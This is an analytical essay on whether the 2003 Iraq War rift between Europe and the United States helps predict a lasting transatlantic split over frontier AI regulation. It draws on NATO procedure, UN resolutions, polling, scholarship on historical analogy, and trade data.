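# Does the Iraq War rift between Europe and the United States predict a split over frontier AI rules?

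## What the comparison claims and how to test it

In early 2003 several European allies of the United States, above all France and Germany, publicly opposed its planned invasion of Iraq. The quarrel was bitter, but within a few years the same governments were working together again. Europe and the United States now disagree about regulating artificial intelligence. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and the United States has no federal equivalent. Does the Iraq rift help predict whether the EU and the US will end up with lastingly different rules for the most capable AI models?

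The Iraq War rift probably doesn't predict much about a split over frontier AI rules. The Iraq dispute was about a single military decision and eased considerably once that decision was in the past, whereas AI rules are written into statutes that stay in force until legislators change them. The episode is more useful for testing the narrower idea that a security dispute between allies will eventually damage their cooperation on trade and regulation.

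Nobody seems to have worked the comparison out in print, so there is no standard version to assess. It also supports opposite forecasts depending on where it ends. If it ends in spring 2003, when close allies had split over how to handle an uncertain danger, it suggests they will split over AI too, but if it ends a few years later, after the rift had closed, it suggests the AI gap will also close. Both forecasts depend on an explanation of why the allies split and why they reconciled, and that explanation is the part to test.

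### Two organisations with overlapping members

Part of the 2003 quarrel took place inside NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, a military alliance of the United States, Canada and most European countries. Its members promise to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. The alliance grew from twelve members at its founding in 1949 to nineteen in 2003 and thirty-two now, through nine rounds of enlargement by the count in the Atlantic Council's *NATO’s decision process has an Achilles’ heel*.

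Unlike NATO, the European Union makes laws for its members. Its twenty-seven member states have handed part of their lawmaking power to common institutions, mainly over economic matters such as trade, competition and product safety. The United States is not a member and has no vote. Twenty-three countries belong to both organisations, but Austria and Ireland are in the EU and not NATO, while Norway and Turkey are in NATO and not the EU. Britain is the important case because its membership changed. In 2003 it belonged to both and was America's chief partner in the invasion, but it left the EU in 2020 and now makes its own AI policy. So the European countries involved in the Iraq dispute are not quite the same set as those covered by the AI Act.

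NATO decides by consensus. It says that it holds no votes and that governments consult until they reach a decision all can accept, though sometimes they agree to disagree. Consensus is a looser standard than unanimity. The Congressional Research Service (2003) explained that unanimity would require every government to vote in favour, while consensus requires only that none states an objection. It gave the example of Greece, which was immensely uncomfortable with going to war against Serbia over Kosovo but let its allies proceed by not objecting. The rule does not appear in NATO's founding treaty. It grew out of practice, according to FOI (2024), the Swedish defence research agency, and some US senators proposed abolishing it in 2003 after the dispute over Iraq.

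One objecting government can therefore block NATO action, but an ally can still act outside the alliance with whatever partners it can find, as the United States did in Iraq.

The EU requires unanimity for some decisions, such as admitting a new member or revising its treaties. Most ordinary EU laws, including the AI Act, need a majority in the European Parliament and a "qualified majority" of national governments, meaning at least 55 per cent of the states with at least 65 per cent of the population. A government that loses the vote must still apply the law, and a Californian company that sells into the EU must obey it.

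A split over AI rules could last longer than the Iraq rift. A failure to agree in NATO leaves resentment but no document, whereas an EU law is enforced by officials and fines and stays in force even if relations improve.

### What frontier models are and why governments regulate them

The rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a handful of mostly American companies build. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines them more narrowly, as highly capable foundation models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. Foundation models are trained on very large bodies of data and can be adapted to many tasks.

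Much of governments' interest in frontier models comes from the danger they pose. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for thieves, and one that helps biologists can help someone make a weapon. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they are racing to release them. So governments have looked for ways to make developers test for dangerous abilities, disclose what they find and report accidents.

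Europe and the United States share those motives. *How Wide is the Atlantic* (Gundani-Charumbira, 2026) reports the view of Joseph Dunne, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, that both built their AI policy on the same concerns for trustworthy, safe and competitive systems. Their market positions differ. The United States produced about forty large foundation models in 2025, China fifteen and the EU three, according to *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?* (Chhangani and Kumar, 2025). Europe is writing safety rules for a product it mostly buys from abroad, which gives American companies and politicians a direct stake in those rules.

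### What would count as a split

Regulatory fragmentation is a lasting state in which the same product faces different rules in different places. The word "lasting" matters here, since a law that takes effect in one country a year before its twin takes effect in another creates only a delay. When people warn of a transatlantic split over AI, they may have any of these in mind:

- **Different laws.** The EU binds developers through the AI Act, while Washington has mostly relied on voluntary frameworks.
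- **Different company practice.** A developer runs a safety test on the model it sells in Europe and skips the test on the version it sells at home.
- **Different models available to users.** An American gets a new model in March, and a Belgian waits until autumn or never gets it.

The last two examples are hypothetical, and neither necessarily follows from the first. A company may find it cheaper to run one safety programme worldwide, so its practice would be the same even where statutes differ. Users could also get different models under identical statutes if one government used an export control, an order limiting which foreign people or firms may receive a technology, to keep a model in the country.

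A split over frontier AI rules would not necessarily divide Europe from the United States. According to Gundani-Charumbira, some American states are legislating in ways that resemble Europe's. California has a transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act also requires them to report incidents, and Illinois legislators have passed SB 315, which requires independent safety audits. American states had no comparable role in the 2003 dispute because they cannot decide whether the country goes to war.

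### How to judge a historical analogy

Politicians often use history to justify their decisions, and much scholarship concludes that they use it badly. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong wrote one of the standard studies, *Analogies at War*, about the American decisions in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Khong (2021) returns to the central example in *Beware of Munich*. President Lyndon Johnson wrote himself a note equating giving in over Vietnam with Munich, the 1938 meeting at which Britain conceded Czechoslovak territory to Hitler. Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was not like Munich, but Johnson went ahead.

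Khong explains that people use an analogy not only to describe a situation but also to judge how high the stakes are, whether it is right to act and how likely action is to succeed. By drawing attention to likenesses, an analogy also hides differences that may be crucial. The Munich analogy rests on the further assumption that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938, which nobody can check. The Iraq comparison has a hidden assumption too, that the allies "got over it" because of something in their relationship, and that the same thing could help resolve a dispute about legislation.

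Harvard's Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). In Donato's summary (*A Framework for Foresight*, 2024), decision-makers should first separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, then list the likenesses and differences between the present case and the past one. The *Applied History Manifesto*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives a simple version of May's procedure, which is to write down the analogy and list points under it in two columns, "similar" and "different". It advises anyone who cannot find at least three points for each column to consult a historian. One co-author compared the Europe of 1914 with present-day rivalry between the United States and China, found seven points for each column, and concluded that war in the next decade was likelier than he had thought, though still unlikely. The method can deliver little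 more than a modest shift in probability like this one.

The disputes over Iraq and AI are alike in several ways. Many of the governments are the same. Both disputes involve a danger that nobody can measure well, Iraq's suspected weapons then and the abilities of future AI models now. Both also look like disagreements about means rather than aims. France and Germany wanted Iraq free of banned weapons but wanted inspectors to ensure it, and Chhangani and Kumar argue that Washington and Brussels often agree on broad goals for AI but differ on how to achieve them. Europe's dependence on America is also common to both, on its armed forces in the first case and its AI models in the second.

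The Iraq War differs from a dispute over AI rules in three ways. Governments fought the war, whereas private companies build the models and must comply at once with the rules of every jurisdiction where they operate. AI laws also apply every day, unlike a one-time invasion. The allies argued about Iraq in a forum where both sides had a seat, but Europe and the United States have no shared forum that makes AI law.

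Counting the entries doesn't settle whether the comparison holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments, but that similarity gives no reason to expect congruent lines to gather in groups because swans of one colour do.

The entry also sets out a stricter standard from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The feature one wants to carry over must be causally connected, within the original case, to the features the two cases share, and the known differences must not include anything essential to that connection. According to the entry, her causal condition is somewhat too strict as a general rule, since people draw good inferences from strong correlations without knowing the cause. A single historical episode provides no correlation,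 so the condition seems right here. Under it, a difference between the two disputes matters a lot if it affects whatever drove or ended the Iraq quarrel, and hardly at all otherwise. It may not matter that one dispute involved tanks and the other involves software, but it probably matters that one ended in an event and the other in a statute.

### What one case can prove

One case can refute a claim that something always happens. If trade and regulatory cooperation carried on through the worst of 2003, then a security quarrel between allies does not always wreck them. But one case cannot establish how often such quarrels spread, or which of several causes was responsible for the outcome. Britain's part in the Iraq war shows how hard it is to identify the cause. Kramer and Muttreja (2022), in *International relations*, summarise an article in which the historian Richard Toye calls the British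 failure over-determined, meaning that more than enough causes were at work to produce it. When several causes were each sufficient, imagining events without one of them does not change the outcome, and historians cannot rerun events to compare.

The same problem arises when researchers compare AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and several acknowledge the same limits: a sample of one, no way to observe what would otherwise have happened, and a possibly biased record. Hatz still thinks the comparison is worthwhile, partly because differences can also be informative. For example, critics of an international AI inspectorate modeled on the nuclear one learned a good deal by asking why software is harder to monitor than uranium. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argued for transparency by citing tobacco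 and oil companies that misrepresented critical data. It added that AI companies need not share either industry's motives or trajectory. The lesson is that companies may withhold inconvenient evidence, and it can hold without a forecast that AI will follow the same path as tobacco.

The political scientist Alexander George warned in *Knowledge for Statecraft* (1999) that lessons from a single case are dangerous. He added that Neustadt and May had told officials not to rely on one analogy but had not explained how to draw lessons from many. His method was to ask the same questions about a series of comparable cases and look for the conditions under which a policy tends to work. For AI rules, that means comparing Iraq with disputes that were about regulation from the start, such as the long argument over sending Europeans' personal data to America, in which two successive agreements have already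 been struck down.

### Three tests

The comparison raises three questions about cause. The first is what caused the 2003 split. If the allies fell out over something that also divides them on AI, such as how to act on a danger nobody can measure or how far Europe is willing to trust American power, the precedent may help predict a split over AI rules. If they fell out over the war itself, neither the rift nor the recovery is much of a guide.

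Another test is whether the quarrel over Iraq damaged cooperation on trade and regulation, an effect called spillover. If there was little spillover in 2003, pessimists lose one argument for expecting it from a dispute over AI. They may still be right, because a frontier model is both a commercial product and a security asset, and whatever kept the war apart from commerce may not exist for a dispute that involves both commerce and security.

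New leaders, a shared threat and the passage of time may each have helped repair the alliance after the Iraq War. The question for each is whether it could also change a law. A friendlier president can quickly change the tone of a summit, but amending an EU regulation takes a proposal from the European Commission and votes by Parliament and national governments, and they would need their own reason to make the change.

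Neustadt and May also advised asking in advance what new evidence would change a presumption. Proof that the Iraq dispute froze transatlantic talks on regulation would count heavily against the provisional answer above. So would a long-running dispute over rules that ended merely because relations between the governments improved.

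## How the allies split over Iraq and how cooperation returned

The governments that would soon split over Iraq were still voting together on 8 November 2002, when the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. The resolution found Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and offered it a "final opportunity to comply". According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), the Council also ordered weapons inspections to resume within 45 days and repeated its warning of "serious consequences" for further violations. The resolution did not specify those consequences or who would decide when to impose them.

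Governments interpreted the resolution differently. Ireland's ambassador, Richard Ryan, told the Council that it was "about disarmament, not war", UN News (2002) reported, and another ambassador insisted that any use of force would need the Council's prior and explicit authorisation. The administration of President George W. Bush thought it already had the authority it needed. The Council's unanimity depended on wording that each side could read its own way, so it could last only until someone proposed using force.

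The two sides had been moving apart since the summer. *An Elective Partnership* (Steinberg 2003) is an early account of the rift, written while it was still going on by James Steinberg, a former deputy national security adviser to President Clinton. He dated the rift's start to a speech in which Vice-President Dick Cheney suggested that the United States might use force alone, and to Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's decision to centre the end of his re-election campaign on opposing any military action. By January, Steinberg thought, the alliance was in its greatest crisis since 1956, when Washington forced Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt at Suez. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, likened Germany to Libya and Cuba for its lack of support. At a conference in Munich, Germany's foreign minister answered the American case for war by saying "I am not convinced".

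### Two weeks in February 2003

In mid-January the United States had asked NATO for help in case of war, seeking much more than protection for Turkey, the only ally that bordered Iraq. The American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported that Washington soon had to drop its requests for a NATO peacekeeping role in postwar Iraq and for the use of alliance equipment by countries that joined the campaign (RFE/RL, 2003).

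On 6 February the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, discussed what remained and reached no conclusion. Secretary General George Robertson then opened a "silence procedure" with a deadline of Monday 10 February. NATO's *Consultations on measures to protect Turkey* (2003) describes this as a routine procedure in which a decision takes effect automatically unless a member objects in time. On the morning of the deadline, France, Germany and Belgium objected. Turkey responded by invoking Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, under which allies consult whenever one of them believes its territory, independence or security is under threat. Robertson said no ally had formally used the article before, according to RFE/RL, and the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, said NATO now faced "a crisis of credibility".

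The three governments argued that planning for Turkey's defence would "send a signal" that war was inevitable while inspectors were still at work. Robertson and the other sixteen replied that prudent planning for an ally in need did not prejudge anything at the UN. Robertson also said that everyone accepted the duty to defend Turkey and disagreed only about timing.

*Staying on Course*, a paper from Belgium's Egmont Institute, gives a more sympathetic reading of the objectors. It argues that Turkey's defence was never the real subject of the debate. On this account, the three opposed other American requests, such as replacing US troops in the Balkans or having allied ships guard the US Navy's passage through the eastern Mediterranean, because those requests assumed that war would come whatever the inspectors found. The order of events supports this only in part. On 12 February Robertson made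 a new proposal that dealt specifically with Turkey's defensive needs, but that evening NATO's spokesman reported that the objectors had not changed their position, so by then they were holding out over Turkey's defence itself.

Robertson got round them by taking the question to the Defence Planning Committee on 16 February. Every ally had a seat there except France, which had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. Germany and Belgium still had to consent, and the talks lasted thirteen hours. Belgium held out longest and won several sentences in NATO's *Decision Sheet of the Defence Planning Committee* (2003) that supported the search for a peaceful solution at the UN, confined the decision to Turkey's defence and left all later decisions open. One diplomat complained that Belgium's original demands had come close to "subordinating NATO to the United Nations". On 19 February the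 committee authorised the measures: surveillance aircraft, missile defences and units trained to deal with chemical and biological weapons.

The dispute over the war continued after the dispute over Turkey ended, which had taken about a month. On 1 March Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops use the country as a staging ground. The United States and Britain then gave up seeking the Security Council's approval and publicly blamed France. Steinberg noted that they had singled out a NATO ally rather than Russia or China. The invasion began on 20 March.

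### Europe against itself

European governments were themselves divided over Iraq. On 30 January, eight European leaders published a joint letter supporting the American position, now usually called the Letter of Eight. In *Europe And America Must Stand United*, Aznar, Durão Barroso and colleagues wrote that the transatlantic relationship "must not become a casualty" of Iraq's threats to world security, and that the Security Council would lose its credibility if Iraq went on defying it. The signatories led Spain, Portugal, Italy, Britain and Denmark, which were in the EU, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which were about to join.

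The letter did not endorse war without the UN, and analysts quoted in RFE/RL's *Europe/U.S.: Split Highlighted As Eight European Leaders Back U.S. On Iraq* (2003) found no direct contradiction between it and the French and German position. It caused offence more because of how it came about. Tony Blair and José María Aznar had reportedly started it, nobody seems to have asked France or Germany to sign, and Greece, which was then chairing the EU's meetings, reportedly knew nothing in advance. None of this broke EU law. The legal scholar Gabriel von Toggenburg explained that members had to try for a common foreign policy but did not have to achieve one, which is a much weaker obligation than a regulation such as the AI Act imposes.

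On 5 February ten more governments took Washington's side. The Vilnius Group (Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Macedonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia) declared that the United States had presented "compelling evidence" and that they were prepared to join a coalition to enforce Resolution 1441. The group existed to win its members a place in NATO, so it had strong reasons to please Washington whatever it thought of the evidence. The next day RFE/RL counted eighteen European governments behind the American position. President Jacques Chirac said the candidates for EU membership among them had missed a good opportunity to keep quiet.

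EU leaders agreed on a common position on 17 February, the day after the NATO settlement, and thirteen acceding and candidate countries then accepted it. According to the Greek prime minister, Costas Simitis, quoted in ReliefWeb's *Joint position on Iraq adopted by the "15* (2003), the position was that Iraq had to disarm completely and that Europe wanted this to happen peacefully. Every government could accept both goals as long as they did not have to decide which took priority.

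Voters were much less divided than their leaders. Manchin's *War With Iraq* reported a telephone survey of 15,080 people in thirty European countries in late January 2003, in which 82 per cent of people in the EU's member states and 75 per cent in the candidate countries opposed an American attack without UN backing. The share who thought such an attack justified was 27 per cent in Britain, 30 per cent among Czechs and 8 per cent in Hungary, whose prime minister had signed the letter. Rumsfeld had contrasted an "old Europe" of France and Germany with a friendlier new one to the east, which described governments fairly well but their citizens poorly.

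For *America's Image Further Erodes, Europeans Want Weaker Ties*, the Pew Research Center polled the United States and eight other countries in the week before the invasion. Spaniards opposed joining the war by 81 to 13 per cent, and only 21 per cent of Poles and 17 per cent of Italians were in favour. Even in Britain 51 per cent were against. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the United States had fallen since the previous year from 75 to 48 per cent in Britain and from 70 to 34 per cent in Italy. The figures for war support are not exactly comparable across countries, because Pew asked people in Britain, Spain, Italy and Poland about their own country's participation, but asked the French and Germans about the use of force by "the U.S. and other allies".

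### What the allies disagreed about

The disputes over Iraq and AI might both stem partly from different attitudes among Europeans and Americans to dangers that nobody can measure. But the allies agreed more about the danger from Iraq than their insults suggest. Supporters and opponents of the war all wanted Iraq to disarm, and 73 per cent of the French and 71 per cent of Germans told Pew that Iraqis would be better off in the long run if Iraq disarmed and Saddam Hussein lost power. The allies differed over how long to give the inspectors and whether the United States needed anyone's permission to go to war.

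Steinberg traced that second question to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Bush administration now considered the threat of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction so great that relying heavily on other countries or on international law would be irresponsible. European governments, which had spent decades pooling their sovereignty, put more faith in rules that bind everyone. They had already quarrelled with Washington over the Kyoto climate treaty, the International Criminal Court and the treaty against landmines. Iraq was the most serious in a series of disputes about whether the United States should submit to common rules.

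That part does resemble the argument about AI, in which American companies face rules made in Brussels. The attitude to risk carries over less well, because the two sides have switched positions. In 2003 the Americans wanted to act on a danger before anyone could prove it, and most of Europe wanted more evidence. With AI, the EU has legislated partly against harms that are still forecasts, and Washington has not. So the two disputes can't both be explained by one side of the Atlantic always being quicker to act on an uncertain threat.

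The European line-up is also different. Britain, Spain, Poland and Denmark backed Washington in 2003, and all but Britain now apply the EU's AI Act. An EU government that sides with Washington on AI can still argue for softer rules within the bloc, but it can't opt out of the Act to join a US-led coalition, as governments could over Iraq.

### A change of committee and three UN resolutions

The allies' first step in repairing the split was to move the decision to a different committee on 16 February. NATO had done the same in 1991, before the first Gulf War, when it sent its mobile force to south-eastern Turkey over French objections, as RFE/RL recalled in 2003. Changing committees could exclude only France, and only because France had left NATO's military structure 37 years earlier. But it let the alliance do what Turkey had asked without any member having to change its position on Iraq.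 NATO agreed to end the measures on 16 April, a week after Baghdad fell, according to DW's *NATO to Lead Peacekeepers in Afghanistan* (2003).

The Security Council took longer to mend, and it did so in three votes over a little more than a year.

On 22 May 2003 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1483, which lifted trade and financial sanctions on Iraq and recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers with responsibilities under international law. Fourteen members voted in favour and Syria did not take part (United Nations, 2003). France voted yes, though it said the resolution was not perfect, about two months after Washington had accused it of wrecking the search for a common policy. It did so because the war had already happened, and refusing to lift the sanctions would have punished Iraqis without undoing the invasion.

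Resolution 1511 followed on 16 October and authorised a multinational force under American command. The vote was unanimous, with Syria included, but it brought little practical support. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Calls for Power to Be Returned* (2003), France, Germany and Russia jointly said that the resolution had not created the conditions for them to send troops or to pay more than they already did. France and Germany were giving only their share of €200 million in EU aid, of which Germany was covering about €50 million, according to DW's *"Old Europe" Endorses Iraq Resolution, Says No to Troops, Money* (2003). Secretary of State Colin Powell said he expected no major contribution from any of the three.

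The last of the series, Resolution 1546, passed unanimously on 8 June 2004. It endorsed an Iraqi interim government and welcomed the end of the occupation by 30 June. Germany's ambassador said that the drafters had largely included the amendments he and the French had proposed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Endorses Formation of Sovereign Interim Government in Iraq* (2004). France voted yes even though the resolution did not give Iraq's government the final say over sensitive offensives by foreign troops, which France had wanted.

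None of the three resolutions approved the decision to invade, which is probably why they could pass. The war's opponents had never been against rebuilding Iraq, and with each vote the United States gave them a bit more influence over how to do it. But its main practical aim in returning to the Council was to get soldiers and money, and France and Germany provided almost none of either.

### Kabul and Baghdad

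NATO's largest joint operation of the following decade began during the quarrel over Iraq. The International Security Assistance Force, which had a UN mandate, had been protecting Kabul since the end of 2001, with the lead country changing about every six months. On 16 April 2003, four weeks after the invasion of Iraq, the allies agreed that NATO would take command of the force. NATO (2003) said it was acting at the request of Germany, the Netherlands and Canada, and that its members already supplied 95 per cent of the troops. NATO took command on 11 August and called the operation its first mission beyond the Euro-Atlantic area.

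The dates don't fit very well with reading this as Germany's attempt to make up for its refusal over Turkey. Ruiz Palmer (2003), writing in NATO's magazine, recounts that Germany and the Netherlands had asked for the alliance's help with the force in the autumn of 2002 and that the Council approved it on 17 October, before Resolution 1441. The two countries took command in Kabul in February 2003, the same month in which Germany was blocking the plans for Turkey, and immediately asked the Council for more help. Their reasons were largely logistical, since every rotation meant finding a new lead country, moving the operation's headquarters between capitals and flying a new command staff to Kabul.

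The allies kept working together on one track at NATO while they argued on the other. Ruiz Palmer thought that a NATO command in Afghanistan would have seemed "virtually unthinkable" before the alliance's Prague summit in November 2002. The allies agreed to it in April 2003, only weeks after what Steinberg called six of the most challenging months in NATO's history. In May 2003 Poland, which supported the war, asked NATO to help plan its part in the American-led force in Iraq. The precedent it cited was NATO's earlier help to the Netherlands and to Germany, one of the war's loudest opponents.

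NATO itself began a small mission in Iraq the following year. At their Istanbul summit in June 2004, the allies agreed to help train Iraqi security forces, as the interim government had requested. France insisted on training Iraqis only outside the country, and Schröder said no German soldiers would go. The allies left the details vague enough for both countries to agree. The mission ran until 2011 and trained over 5,000 soldiers and 10,000 police in Iraq, by NATO's figures.

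NATO states in one place that all the allies contributed to the training effort in Iraq, but in a history of its assistance there, it puts the number at "over a dozen". The first claim may include payments to a trust fund, to which 26 allies gave €17.5 million, an average of less than €700,000 each. A contribution of that size was enough to show that a government no longer opposed the mission, without committing it to the war.

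### Bush in Brussels, and new leaders in Berlin and Paris

In February 2005, a month after Bush's second term began, he and his new secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, both travelled to Europe. Bush visited NATO and also the EU's institutions, which American presidents had rarely visited.

Peterson, Doherty and colleagues were interviewing officials on both sides at that time for *Review of the Framework for Relations*, a study the European Commission had ordered. A clear majority of the interviewees thought relations had improved and were still improving. The White House had started to consult European governments more widely, but the interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered. Some saw the new willingness to listen as the key to a harmonious relationship. Others thought kinder words did not guarantee agreement, and listed subjects on which the two sides still differed, including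 Iran, climate change and the International Criminal Court. Interviewees closer to the Bush administration tended to be more optimistic, which is a reason to discount some of the optimism.

A dispute from the same weeks supports the doubters. EU governments were preparing to lift the ban on arms sales to China imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. On 2 February the US House of Representatives voted 411 to 3 to deplore the plan, and in March the Senate unanimously urged the EU to keep the ban. The EU kept it, which Peterson and colleagues attribute to the strength of American opposition and a new Chinese law that could authorise force against Taiwan. Bush's visit may have made the conversation easier, but pressure and events in Asia changed the EU's plans.

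Angela Merkel then replaced Schröder in November 2005, after an early election. She was a natural partner for Washington, having written in the *Washington Post* in February 2003 that Schröder did not speak for all Germans. In France, Nicolas Sarkozy succeeded Chirac in May 2007 and set out to be the country's most openly pro-American president in decades.

Merkel and Sarkozy deserve some credit for ending the rift, but less than they often get. Relations were already improving in the spring of 2005, while Schröder and Chirac were both still in office, and neither Merkel nor Sarkozy reversed their country's decision not to send troops to fight in Iraq. Elections could also strain relations. In March 2004 Spanish voters threw out Aznar's party, and the new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, brought Spain's soldiers home from Iraq within weeks, which caused a new dispute with Washington.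 The governments reconciled almost entirely while Bush, the man most Europeans blamed, was still president. New leaders seem to have sped up a recovery that was under way for other reasons, mainly that the invasion had already happened and could no longer be blocked.

The last step was France's return to NATO's integrated military structure, which Sarkozy announced in March 2009 and the allies welcomed at their summit in Strasbourg and Kehl the next month. French generals took over two of the alliance's commands, though France stayed out of the nuclear planning group. The return reversed a decision from 1966, not anything that happened in 2003. It also removed the reason for the Defence Planning Committee, which had met without France, and NATO abolished that committee in 2010. The allies can therefore no longer use it to get around a French objection.

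### What did not recover

Governments were cooperating again within about two years, but public opinion took much longer to recover. In June 2003 the Pew Research Center's *Views of a Changing World 2003* (2003) reported that the quick military victory had modestly improved America's image, but that opinions of the United States in most countries were still markedly lower than a year earlier. The German Marshall Fund's yearly *Transatlantic Trends* surveys found that 64 per cent of Europeans thought strong American leadership in the world desirable in 2002. By 2006, after governments had resumed cooperating, only 37 per cent did.

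In Pew's March 2003 survey, among people who thought American policy was hurting their country, 76 per cent in France and 68 per cent in Germany blamed Bush rather than America in general. This suggested that opinion would improve when he left, and it did. According to the German Marshall Fund, European approval of the president's handling of foreign policy rose from 19 per cent for Bush in 2008 to 77 per cent for Barack Obama in 2009. This is the best evidence from the episode that a new leader helped heal the rift, but it concerns public opinion rather than government policy.

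Trust in American intelligence is harder to measure, but there are signs that the war damaged it deeply. Inspectors never found the stockpiles of weapons that Powell had described to the Security Council. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the British parliament to approve joining American strikes on Syria, and admitted during the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. Parliament voted against joining. In February 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned the Security Council that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and acknowledged that some people doubted him because earlier American intelligence had proved wrong. Several European governments did doubt the warning, which turned out to be right.

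Interest in a separate European defence also outlasted the crisis. In Pew's survey, majorities in four of the five West European countries wanted Europe to take a more independent approach to security and diplomacy. In Britain 48 per cent did, more than wanted to stay as close to the United States as before. In April 2003 France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg held a defence summit and proposed an EU military planning headquarters separate from NATO's. The US government was furious. By the end of the year Britain, France and Germany had agreed on a compromise of a small EU planning cell and an EU presence at NATO's headquarters. A later French government still made American acceptance of European defence part of the bargain for returning to NATO's commands.

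### Was it a lasting divergence?

Scholars and former officials started arguing about what the crisis meant before it was over. The most influential pessimistic argument, made beforehand, was *Power and Weakness* (2002) by the American foreign-policy writer Robert Kagan. He argued that Americans and Europeans no longer shared a view of the world because they no longer had comparable power. In his view, strong countries are more willing to use force and less willing to tolerate threats, while weak countries prefer law and negotiation, which restrain the strong. Europe could act on that preference because American soldiers guaranteed its security. If Kagan was right, the rift over Iraq resulted from this difference in power, and a new president would not end the underlying disagreement.

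Ivo Daalder, who had worked on European affairs in Clinton's White House, made a related argument in *The End of Atlanticism* (2003). He argued that neither side's foreign policy still centred on the alliance, now that the Soviet Union was gone and Washington was preoccupied with terrorism. He did not think a complete break was inevitable, but he expected the two sides to keep drifting apart unless their leaders made a deliberate effort to stop it.

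Steinberg answered Kagan soon after the war began. He accepted that the old basis of the alliance had gone, but he thought most Americans knew they couldn't reach their main goals alone and most Europeans knew that law and institutions were not enough. Philip Gordon and Jeremy Shapiro went further in *Allies at War* (2004), their book on the crisis. They argued that Iraq was an unusually divisive problem that arose just after an unusually traumatic attack, and that leaders on both sides handled it badly. In their view, different choices could have kept the allies together, and more careful diplomacy could reunite them.

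Kagan's theory fits European public opinion well but is a poor fit for what governments did. Voters in nearly every European country disliked the idea of an American war without the UN, as he would have predicted. But Poland supported the war and Belgium opposed it, though both were weak by American standards. Relative power can't explain that difference, whereas Poland's history with Russia and its hope of American protection can. Libya is an even harder case for the theory. In March 2011, France and Britain pressed for military action there and had to persuade a hesitant Obama administration. They took care to get a Security Council resolution first, so they still respected legal authority, but they were not reluctant to use force. Germany abstained from the vote on the resolution.

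Daalder's version is harder to test because it predicts drift without saying by when. His point about attention has held up fairly well, as later administrations focused increasingly on China. His fear that the relationship would break down was too pessimistic for the years after 2003, but that forecast assumed leaders would not make the effort he asked for, and they made some of it.

The evidence fits Gordon and Shapiro's account best. Cooperation returned quickly and under most of the same leaders, as one would expect if the rift came from a particular decision rather than a permanent difference in outlook. Their account explains the lasting damage less well, though a quarrel with accidental causes can still have lasting effects. In 2022, an avoidable mistake from 2003 was still making it harder for an American secretary of state to be believed.

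### Earlier crises

In *Why NATO Endures* (2009), the political scientist Wallace Thies pointed out that commentators had been announcing the alliance's terminal crisis almost since it was founded. Democracies argue in public, which makes their quarrels look worse than they are, but they don't fear each other and they want each other's approval. Thies concluded that an alliance of democracies has a built-in tendency to heal itself. Several of the officials whom Peterson and colleagues interviewed in 2005 also doubted that the low point over Iraq was much lower than earlier ones.

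Suez fits his argument well. In the autumn of 1956 Britain and France, together with Israel, attacked Egypt to regain control of the canal. Their ally the United States forced them into a humiliating halt, partly by refusing to support the falling pound. Yet within two years Washington had agreed to share nuclear weapons designs with Britain. France, however, decided that it could not rely on the Americans and pressed ahead with its own nuclear weapons, which it still has.

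NATO's record of surviving crises is weak evidence that it will survive the next one, because any alliance that still exists has survived every crisis so far. The record is better evidence of how particular quarrels end, and the most useful case is France's withdrawal from NATO's integrated commands in 1966. President Charles de Gaulle also told the allies to remove their troops and headquarters from French soil. NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium, and France remained a member and a fairly cooperative one. The quarrel was over in a few years.

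France's 1966 withdrawal from NATO's integrated military command lasted until 2009. Every president after de Gaulle inherited it, including several who got on well with Washington, and it stayed in force because undoing it would have taken political effort and leaving it alone took very little. The bad feeling of 2003 faded partly because no such arrangement kept it going. An AI law looks more like the 1966 withdrawal in that respect, because it would remain until legislators changed it.

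## Trade, investment and financial rules during the Iraq dispute

The Iraq dispute produced no law that would prolong it, but it could still have done lasting damage if governments, companies or shoppers had carried their anger into trade and regulation. Many people expected this. In March 2003 the *Washington Post* wrote that the animosity was almost certain to spread to transatlantic trade. By January 2004 American executives had set up a group, Business for Diplomatic Action, because they feared that dislike of the United States would drive away customers abroad.

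Davis and Meunier's *Business as Usual* (2011) checked those fears against the figures and found very little to support them.

### Hostile events and trade figures

Davis and Meunier's first test covered the United States and 152 other countries from 1990 to 2004. They used a dataset of hostile events between each pair of countries, which a computer program had extracted from Reuters news reports. Each event had a score, such as 10 for a military attack, 5.6 for a cut in aid and 2.4 for a formal complaint. They added up the scores for each quarter and tested whether trade in the next quarter fell short of what a gravity model predicted. A gravity model estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Theirs also allowed for exchange rates, alliances, trade agreements and a common language.

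Hostile events made no reliable difference to American imports, exports or investment abroad. In one version of the calculation, 10 per cent more hostility went with a fall in exports of less than 1 per cent. For Japan, hostility went with slightly more exports and investment, if anything. But most of these quarrels were mild, and an average over 152 countries could easily hide the effect of a serious one, so Davis and Meunier also looked at France by itself.

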